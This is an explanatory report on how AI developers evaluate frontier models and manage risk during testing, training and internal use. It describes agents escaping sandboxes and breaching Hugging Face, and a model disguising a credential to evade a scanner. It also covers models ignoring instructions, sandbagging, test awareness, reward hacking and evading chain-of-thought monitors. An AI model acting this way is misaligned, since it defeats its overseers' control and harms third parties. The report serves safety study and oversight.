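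The main measure was whether people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI models succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five without (6.6 per cent). That difference is far too small to suggest that the models hindered people, since one more success in the AI group would have made the counts equal.

The other results were slightly more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, although this difference also fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. Their 95 per cent range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a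 modest hindrance, no effect or more than a doubling. They also did this analysis after the trial, because so few people had finished the tasks.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect of AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

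The trial is still stronger evidence about novices than any written test, and it suggests that written tests can overstate how much a model helps novices. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices could not always tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches things that text does not. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

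These results do not show that newer models are safe. Wrong sequences held participants back in the DNA task, and a model that makes fewer such errors would remove that obstacle even if the participants were no more skilled. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology models had already reduced errors of this kind since the trial. Users are also becoming more skilled, and developers can connect models to tools that automate laboratory work. For these reasons, the researchers warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. However, models may also help less in practice than they did in the trial, because a real group would have to obtain the laboratory and materials that the trial supplied, and users of a released model would normally face its filters.

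Anthropic has tested a much newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, with teams of experts. According to passages of the system card quoted by thezvi, the teams used the model on two research scenarios, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other rare earths. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without it, compared with 8.4 days for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. In the virus scenario, 13 of 16 participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. However, no report to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at identifying which ideas were new.

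These figures depend on people's estimates of what would have happened without the model, so they are weaker evidence of uplift than a comparison with a control group. Still, the time saved appears to have grown from one model to the next. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2, its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. thezvi agreed but complained that the company had not made clear what higher score would have changed its mind. His complaint is fair, because if a developer chooses the limit only after seeing the result, readers cannot tell whether the test could have led to a different decision.

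### What 300 trials without a failure can prove

Small samples also limit tests that need no human participants. If a developer sends a model 300 independent requests for something dangerous and it refuses them all, its true failure rate may still be above zero but too low to show up in that many trials.

If the model fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of no failures in 300 trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, and at higher rates it is lower still. So if the model passes all 300 trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 per cent. When there are no failures, this bound is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

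A test that puts an upper bound of 1 per cent on the failure rate cannot confidently rule out 10,000 failures in a million uses, though the actual number may be much lower. To lower that bound to one in a million, the developer would need about three million trials without a failure. A coding assistant that destroys files once in a million tasks would almost certainly pass a test of 300 tasks, because the chance of even a single failure would be about 0.03 per cent.

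The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Testing 300 rewordings of ten requests provides much less information than testing 300 different requests. Attackers do not choose prompts at random, and once they find one that works, they can reuse and share it. A low average failure rate therefore offers little protection against them, so developers need red-teaming as well as large samples.

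Anthropic writes that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations. If the old model failed 6 times in 300 and the new one failed 3 times in 300, a company could advertise half as many failures, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Anthropic recommends that developers report the uncertainty in their results so that readers can judge such claims.

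### Refusal rates and single prompts

Even a large test can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. Content-safety tests often count how many requests a model refuses. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes an objection to this from Anthropic's November paper: "When a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure." A model that refused every question about suicide would get a perfect refusal score but leave people without support or directions to human help.

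Refusing too much is also a failure in less sensitive conversations. A person may ask about the right dose of a drug for ordinary medical reasons, and a company may need to know how to protect itself from a cyberattack. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. A developer that reports only the first figure could improve it by making the model less useful. One of Anthropic's system cards includes separate tests for harmful requests, harmless requests and requests whose purpose is unclear, along with tests on child safety, self-harm and eating disorders.

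The paper's other main objection is to tests with only one question and one answer. People often get harmful information from a model gradually, so a model that responds well to the first message may respond badly to the fifth. Kumari describes Anthropic's example of a user who asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question might seem harmless, but together they reveal a plan for a romance scam.

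Anthropic has a second AI model play the user and adapt its messages to the tested model's answers. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point in the conversation. A model with an independent 2 per cent chance of failing on each message would fail in nearly 10 per cent of five-message conversations, so failure rates per message and per conversation are not directly comparable. The test is limited to the approaches that the model playing the user comes up with.

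Evidence from outside Anthropic supports the concern about single prompts. The technology company Cisco tested 15 leading models from five developers. According to CFO Dive, its attacks succeeded between 2 and 65 per cent of the time with single prompts and between 8 and 88 per cent over several messages, depending on the model. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reports that Cisco used roughly 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 longer attacks, and that the results differed enough for single-prompt scores to rank leading models in the wrong order. A customer who relied on those scores could therefore choose a less resistant model.

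Anthropic also distinguishes between observing how a model behaves and finding out what caused the behaviour. A new model may refuse more cyberattack requests than the last one because of a new safeguard, or because of one of the many other ways the two models probably differ. To test the safeguard, the developer should run the same model with and without it.

### Weak elicitation

When testers fail to bring out a model's full ability, the model looks safer than it is. Anthropic faced this problem when it tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could time rare harmful actions to avoid detection. According to thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company considered the model under-elicited enough to undermine confidence in the result, and had no alternative test. He recommended assuming that future models would have this ability.

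Assuming the worst is a sensible default for a severe risk, but a developer that always did so would have no use for tests. It can also look for evidence that its elicitation was good enough. If a day of extra work on prompts and tools raises the score from 30 to 50 per cent, the testers have probably not reached the model's limit. If several teams try different methods and all score near 50 per cent, the figure is more trustworthy. Developers can also check by training the model further on similar tasks, which can reveal ability that prompts alone fail to bring out.

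The same Opus 4.6 assessment included SHADE-Arena, a test in which the model had to complete a harmful side task without attracting attention. The model did worse than its predecessor in some conditions. Anthropic was confident that the lower score was real, but thezvi notes that it did not explain why. A drop like this may reflect a real weakness, poor elicitation or a model that was not trying. All three would produce the same score, so the developer has to publish evidence that rules out the other explanations.

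### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now do this more often and that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected. A model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* gives two possible reasons from Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report. The model might be reluctant to behave dishonestly when a test calls for it, or it might want to be released or to face less monitoring.

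To look for sandbagging in Opus 4.6, Anthropic had an AI grader review a random sample of 1,000 test transcripts from the final model and partly trained checkpoints. This can catch a model whose written reasoning shows that it is holding back. Anthropic thought it unlikely that a model would sandbag without ever saying so. thezvi doubts that developers can count on this for more capable models. This objection is serious because a model able to hide its ability might also be able to hide its reasons.

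Researchers can also use interpretability tools to examine a model's internal activity. Anthropic used these tools to review transcripts from its automated audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, a grader judged that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). These percentages come from audit scenarios, so they do not show how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use.

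cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing almost nothing about whether test awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. The size of this effect greatly affects how accurate an audit is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of the tests it recognises and 5 per cent of those it does not. If it recognises 43 per cent of tests, the audit would find misbehaviour in about 3.3 per cent of transcripts. In real use, where the model never suspects a test, the rate would be 5 per cent. If the model behaved the same way in both situations, the audit would be accurate however many tests the model recognised.

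A developer could estimate how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by running the same scenarios with and without clues that they are artificial. More realistic tests would also help, although Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its risk assessment, that test awareness may be more common than it believes.

### Models that cheat

Some models get a high score without doing what the test was meant to measure. They may find the answers online, exploit a fault in the scoring software or write something that satisfies a careless grader. Testers then have to decide how to count these runs, and their choice can affect the scores more than any difference between models. Suppose a model appears to solve 60 of 100 tasks, but reviewers find that it cheated on 20 of those 60. Its score is 60 per cent if they accept every solution, 40 per cent if they count cheating as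 failure, and 50 per cent if they leave out the 20 tasks.

None of the three figures is right for every purpose. The lowest may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. The highest overstates its skill at the intended work, but breaking a scoring system is another ability that may be relevant to risk. A developer should publish all three figures and explain how it found the cheating.

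Unintended solutions are difficult to detect even in ordinary tests. Anthropic corrected its scores for Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, after better detection software revealed more of them. In the single-agent version, the company marked three more answers as wrong, and the score fell from 83.97 to 83.73 per cent. The correction was small, but nobody knows how many unintended solutions the improved software missed.

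A model that looks for shortcuts can also cause harm during a test. Kumari reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while seeking information about a cybersecurity evaluation they had become focused on solving. Anthropic had incidents too, and according to Ryan, it has since strengthened the isolation of its test environments, paused many evaluations that give models internet access, and begun real-time monitoring of the web-search tests that still need a connection. These precautions make testing safer, but tests without internet access can't measure everything a model could do with it. For abilities that depend on internet access, developers will have to allow a larger margin of error when they compare scores with a threshold.

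## Assessing risk during training and internal use

An assessment just before release can protect customers, but it comes too late to prevent harm the model causes during development. By then the developer has trained the model on tasks with reinforcement learning (RL), evaluated it and often used it for real work. Leading companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, available internally at least six weeks before announcing it.

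A model can be more dangerous during training than after release. It has to run code to learn programming, so the developer gives it a sandbox to work in and rewards it for high scores. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that a model in development may not have completed its safety training. Testers also switch off some safeguards to measure a model's full ability, whereas customers get the finished model with its filters and monitoring.

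Developers also run very large numbers of these tasks, so a risk that seems negligible for a single task can be substantial overall. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of escaping its sandbox on each task, the chance of at least one escape over 10,000 independent tasks is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

Company frameworks have focused on release. The risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 applies to models the company has deployed externally. It covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend that whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it write a separate risk report that includes an argument for why that use is safe.

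### A long-running model whose failures the tests missed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) gives an example from internal use. The company had built a general-purpose model to work by itself for very long periods, and the model had disproved a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI gave some of its staff access to the model, monitored what it did, and saw failures that the company's existing evaluations had not captured.

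In one case the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post results only on Slack, the company's messaging system, but it instead followed the contest rules, which require entrants to submit their work on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Where earlier models had given up, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published its training method. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method and later used it in record-setting entries.

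In another case the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the credential. It described this as a way around the scanner, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. OpenAI's controls mostly judged one action at a time, and each step could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the whole sequence.

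Tests designed for shorter tasks are poorly suited to finding such failures. A half-hour test would have ended before the model escaped the sandbox in the speedrun. The model's persistence also made it useful for difficult mathematics, so OpenAI could not simply train it to give up early.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new evaluations. It found that the model became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained it to remember them better. It also built a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause a session so the user can check it. According to OpenAI, improving the model's results on the new evaluations also made it behave more safely in real use.

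Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. One missed action was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using. The command did nothing because it timed out, but severity should also depend on what the action could have done. Here the damage would probably have stayed on one machine, so OpenAI's rating is defensible.

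The replay is good evidence that OpenAI reduced the failures it already knew about. It is weaker evidence about new ones, because OpenAI chose the situations from past incidents and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after access resumed. On the day it published this account, its security staff discovered that other models had broken into another company during evaluations without this kind of monitoring.

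### What OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. Agents (running copies of the models that can act through tools) escaped their isolation, broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained some private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release, so a pre-release assessment would never have covered it.

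OpenAI had tested its sandbox and trusted it to keep the agents off the internet. However, the sandbox gave them access to a shared service for installing software, and that service could reach the internet. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the service. Testing a sandbox can only show that it withstood the attacks the testers tried, and these models were being evaluated because they might be good at finding new ones.

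OpenAI had also intended the agents to work separately, but the agents used the shared service as a message board, so each could use what others had discovered. The calculation for 10,000 independent tasks would understate this risk, because the first escape makes later ones much easier. Some agents recognised that the activity was wrong and refused to join in, but the breach could still happen as long as enough others took part.

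The difficulty of the tasks was another problem. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and some of these may have had no known solution. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents that could not find a legitimate solution looked for answers elsewhere. Many already had the answer they needed but believed that the scoring software would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

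OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting. They covered many of its frontier RL runs and most internal use of coding agents, which it considered the highest-risk activities, but not these evaluations. OpenAI had also left out the instructions and controls that customers' models have. In a later test, ChatGPT's versions of these reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A developer may need to remove such safeguards to measure an ability, but removing them makes harm more likely, so the test should have stronger isolation and monitoring than usual.

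One warning came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. Another came on 4 July, when heavy activity by agents took down the shared service. The leaders who handled the resulting security incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Staff rebuilt the service, removed the access they knew about and restarted the evaluations. By 8 July agents were back on the internet, and they broke into Hugging Face over the following days. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert.

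On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, published a 91-page analysis. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the two organisations to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. They could therefore check how the agents collaborated during the breach, but the account of what staff saw in May and June comes from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from that account that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

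OpenAI also traced part of the problem to training. During a run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and the training rewarded this. Agents also communicated with each other more often without authorisation. Both trends were visible in the training records before the evaluation began, so OpenAI could have learned by reviewing those records that this model needed stronger containment.

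OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The same approach would probably have done less well in July, because OpenAI has since improved its monitors with hindsight. An alert also has to reach someone who can stop the run. After the incident, OpenAI wrote clearer rules for who must respond and who can approve a restart.

### The August safeguards

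On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. The two-week pause would not have covered the research model behind the breach, but OpenAI had separately quarantined that model's weights and stopped research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed these activities one by one before letting them resume.

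The new safeguards included stronger sandboxes for code that models write, and network controls designed to prevent one compromised service from giving access to the internet or other internal systems. OpenAI also removed vulnerable shared services and began using its own models to attack these boundaries continuously.

For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the incident, OpenAI made monitoring mandatory in all reinforcement learning training and evaluations with tools. It extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. Simple detectors first examine the model's internal activity at each token (a word or piece of a word). If they find something suspicious, more capable automated investigators examine the model's actions, its reasoning and the whole sequence.

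OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. If a serious security violation seems likely, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. According to OpenAI's account, staff carry out the pause, although Fortune (2026) described it as automatic.

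This rule rightly makes a pause the default when there is uncertainty. But the alert and the decision can each take up to half an hour, so a model could continue for about an hour. That would probably have been fast enough in July, when days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the breach, but it might be too slow for a model that already has a way out.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models being monitored, though this varies considerably between workloads. The expense gives developers a reason to monitor only the activities they consider most dangerous. OpenAI had done this before July, and the breach came from an activity it had not been monitoring.

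### Anthropic's pauses and faulty training environments

Anthropic announced its own pauses on 31 August, after discovering that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. An outside evaluation partner had left internet access open by mistake, so the models did not need to escape the test environment. They had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the correct configuration of the test environment.

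Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped internal ones. It also paused higher-risk RL environments (simulated settings where models practise tasks) for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. By the time of the announcement, the evaluations and most RL had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for manual review or a better monitor.

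OpenAI had paused RL on a whole group of models, whereas Anthropic stopped it only in selected kinds of environment. Anthropic's approach interrupts less training, but it works only if the company has correctly identified the dangerous environments. Anthropic's new monitor for its evaluations also responds faster than OpenAI's August procedure, because it blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

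Anthropic had already found problems with its training environments that year. In February it discarded three days of RL on Mythos Preview because the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding caveats to its answers to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic lost only those three days because it was watching the run and had saved an earlier checkpoint. It resumed from that checkpoint and changed the environments.

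By spring, Anthropic was creating RL environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of them. Some rewarded cheating, while others were broken or misconfigured. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. OpenAI's 30-minute rule also depends on people judging whether warnings are real, but under more time pressure.

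To see how much such faults matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable, then tested it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model attacked simulated systems outside its sandbox and tried to tamper with its own reward. Neither the version from before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. This is strong evidence that rewarding cheating can cause wider misbehaviour, because the comparison with the earlier version isolates the effect of the training. The experiment does not show how much harm a few faulty environments would do in an ordinary training run, where most tasks are sound.

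In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise with conflicting signs of whether the setting was real and no permitted solution, but has since added one. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible, took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. That is a large improvement, but the rate is still far too high for a developer to rely on the model's behaviour alone.

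A search of past records can miss incidents. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and identified three. In August, while gathering material for an independent investigation by METR, the company found another from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

### Why developers avoid rewarding the chain of thought

Many of these safeguards depend on models writing down what they intend to do. The agents in the Hugging Face incident often did this, and one wrote that its actions were "arguably unauthorized" but continued anyway. Monitors need this kind of evidence, but training can make it less reliable if the reward depends on the model's reasoning as well as on the result.

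Suppose a model cheats on a programming task and writes in its reasoning that it is cheating. If a grader reads the reasoning and lowers the reward, the model can get a higher reward either by solving the task honestly or by cheating without mentioning it. The grader cannot tell these two responses apart if the cheating is hard to detect in the finished work, so training may encourage either. The developer could then see fewer admissions of cheating while the cheating continued.

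In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally exposed some models' chains of thought to grading during reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a summary on the community site Skool, dates the disclosure to 7 May and lists GPT-5.4 Thinking among the affected models. According to this second-hand account, OpenAI found no clear signs that the models had become harder to monitor. This is only partly reassuring, because a model that had learned to leave its intentions out of its chain of thought would also leave fewer signs for investigators to find.

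Anthropic found the same kind of mistake in a fraction of its own training runs and traced it to several misconfigurations. During the April freeze, it added technical protections against a repeat. The same concern applies to using monitors in training, so when Anthropic adapted its real-time monitor for RL, it changed the design to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it.

A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor even when the model has not learned to hide it. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it had reached the real internet. Anthropic later ran new monitors that review the chain of thought after the fact, and they missed the incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat its actions as having no real consequences. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught this behaviour.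 Developers should therefore check what a model does and which systems it reaches, as well as the reasons it gives.

### The September pause

OpenAI had to stop training again a month after announcing its new safeguards. On 20 September, a research model in training used a configuration error to get around its network isolation and gain limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. In response, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models.

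The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed the paused training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping it, but did not announce the resumption until 23 October. The table lists the main pauses that the two companies disclosed in 2026.

| Company and date | What it stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to production RL environments | Lasted about a month; flagged environments returned once fixed |
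| OpenAI, before 20 July | Staff access to the long-running model | Limited access returned with new safeguards |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | RL on its latest models intended for release | Lasted two weeks; the largest planned run stayed on hold |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Higher-risk RL environments and cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models | Evaluations and most RL resumed; some environments stayed on hold |
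| OpenAI, 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Training resumed on 1 October |

Outsiders can learn little from the length of a pause about whether it was long enough. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports a similar point about the August pause from Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who thinks developers need "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than a fixed delay. To judge whether a company took enough time, outsiders would need to know which tests it had to pass before it resumed.

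In September, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents escaped sandboxes, reached the live internet and communicated across boundaries meant to isolate them, according to the company's account quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. This does not rule out a route that is difficult to exploit, and difficulty had not stopped the agents in July.

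OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It has also built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to IT之家. This shortens the last step in responding to a problem, but a person or an automated system still has to detect the problem and give the order.

METR and Redwood reported on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

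### Safety cases before further training

While the September pause was in force, OpenAI proposed a stricter condition for training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier RL run. The idea of applying safety cases before release is older, since *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) was written mainly with internal deployment in mind.

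The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the three parts of the guidelines. For alignment, the developer should penalise attempts to exploit the environment, remove training tasks that reward cheating and keep automated graders from seeing the chain of thought. It should also track how often the model recognises that it is being tested and set levels at which training must stop. For containment, it should use checkpoints from the training run to attack the sandbox and every service the model could reach, and keep records that nobody can alter. For monitoring, it should watch the run live, alert staff and automatically pause the run before harm occurs.

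Strength in one part can partly make up for weakness in another. If a model has begun to cheat more, the developer may still be able to continue safely in a well-isolated environment with reliable monitoring. In the Hugging Face incident, all three parts were weak. The research model had become more inclined to probe its surroundings, its sandbox was connected to a service with internet access, and no chain-of-thought monitor covered the evaluation. A safety case that required evidence on each point would have given OpenAI several reasons to stop.

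Training changes the model that a safety case covers, so evidence from one checkpoint may no longer hold a few days later if the model has learned a new way to exploit its tools. A developer therefore has to repeat the important tests during training and decide in advance which results would stop the run. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that new abilities make it hard to match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power.

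The September guidelines cover only RL training. Internal use needs a different argument, because employees may give a model access to the internet, company messages and code that a training sandbox would exclude. In November, OpenAI wrote that its new safety reviews also apply before a model moves from research to internal use, and that it monitors all internal deployments that use tools. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the company can let a model advance without the group's review.

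## Deciding whether to release, restrict or stop

Test results rarely settle what a developer should do with a model. The developer still has to judge whether the scores mean the model has crossed a threshold, whether the safeguards are strong enough, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It can then release the model to everyone, offer the model's most dangerous abilities only to vetted users, limit the model to its own staff, or stop working on it.

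### From test results to a decision

Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, staff begin with automated tests, and for each one they choose in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. They put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which consists of leaders from different parts of the company. SAG then either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts. The scores do not bind SAG, which also considers other evidence, including how sound the tests were. This flexibility is useful because tests have flaws, but it also makes an inconvenient result easier to explain away.

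If the model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways the model could cause severe harm in the planned release, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the residual risk. OpenAI can address the risk from malicious users by arguing that the model will not give dangerous help, that monitoring will catch the users in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. It can address the risk from a misaligned model by arguing that the model cannot act alone, that it reliably behaves well, that overseers would stop it, or that it has no access to anything it could damage.

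Each argument needs its own test. Red-teamers can try to get past the model's refusals and record how much effort it takes. They can also try to open new accounts after a ban. OpenAI suggests testing oversight by training a deliberately hostile agent and checking whether the monitors catch it. The company used to repeat its capability tests with the safeguards switched on, but it now calls that approach flawed. An attacker who words the questions differently might still get answers that the model refused to give in the test.

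Residual risk also depends on whether safeguards fail together. Suppose a filter misses one in 20 dangerous requests and monitoring misses one in ten. If the two fail independently, one dangerous request in 200 escapes both. But if the same disguise fools both, the figure could be close to one in 20. Testing each safeguard separately would not show whether they fail together.

SAG then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or proposes stronger safeguards or different release conditions. The standard for sufficient safeguards is vague, so two careful reviewers could read the same Safeguards Report and reach opposite conclusions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the same criticism of the standard's vagueness.

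For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its test results and the reasons for its decision, although it may redact them. It usually publishes this information in a system card. Outsiders therefore tend to see the reasoning only after the company has decided.

### Who recommends, who decides and who can overrule

The table compares OpenAI's framework with the policies that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had in place in the first half of 2025.

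| Company | Who prepares the advice | Who decides | Who can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names | The board can reverse the decision |
| Anthropic | Staff who write the capability and safeguards reports | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust hear of the decision before the company goes ahead |
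| Google DeepMind | Staff who write the safety case | A corporate governance body, such as its AGI Safety Council | The framework names no one |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the executive in charge of carrying out its policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of outside trustees who choose some of the company's directors. The chief executive has less freedom to act alone because the officer must also agree. But one of Anthropic's co-founders was the officer in 2025, so both decision-makers were senior insiders. Google DeepMind left the decision to a group, which makes it harder for outsiders to know who is responsible.

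SAG has the weakest position of these bodies. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can reject its advice. Leadership can also decide without SAG's participation, since the framework specifies that SAG cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information, but it has to learn of a problem early enough to act, because attackers could use a released model until the board reversed the release.

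The main objection to this arrangement is that the person who can overrule the safety staff is also responsible for revenue and launch dates. Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI fear that executives will put profits ahead of safety, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

There are also good reasons to give an executive the final decision. OpenAI's framework makes its leadership responsible for both funding the safeguards and accepting the residual risk, so the person who accepts the risk can also pay to reduce it. A chief executive can weigh legal duties and the drawbacks of delay, which a technical group may not be well placed to judge. It is also easier to hold one named person to account than a committee. However, these reasons do not justify letting the executive decide without SAG. OpenAI could require its chief executive to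 wait for SAG's recommendation, except in an emergency, and to give the board written reasons for rejecting it.

As internal checks, OpenAI records SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary or report a possible breach of the framework. But the quality of SAG's advice depends on the staff who do the assessments. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

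### Acting when a danger cannot be ruled out

A developer may have to decide before it knows whether a model has crossed a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need the next level of protection against chemical and biological weapons. But it could not clearly rule this out as it had for earlier models, so it applied the stronger safeguards. Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a virtual computer. OpenAI treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The company later did the same for cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex.

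Adding safeguards to a model can be worthwhile even when the model is unlikely to be dangerous. Suppose a developer believes there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has crossed a danger threshold. If the developer waits for proof before adding safeguards, it has a 20 per cent chance of releasing a dangerous model without them. Safeguards added as a precaution have an 80 per cent chance of being unnecessary, in which case they cost money and block some legitimate work, but releasing a dangerous model without them could lead to thousands of deaths.

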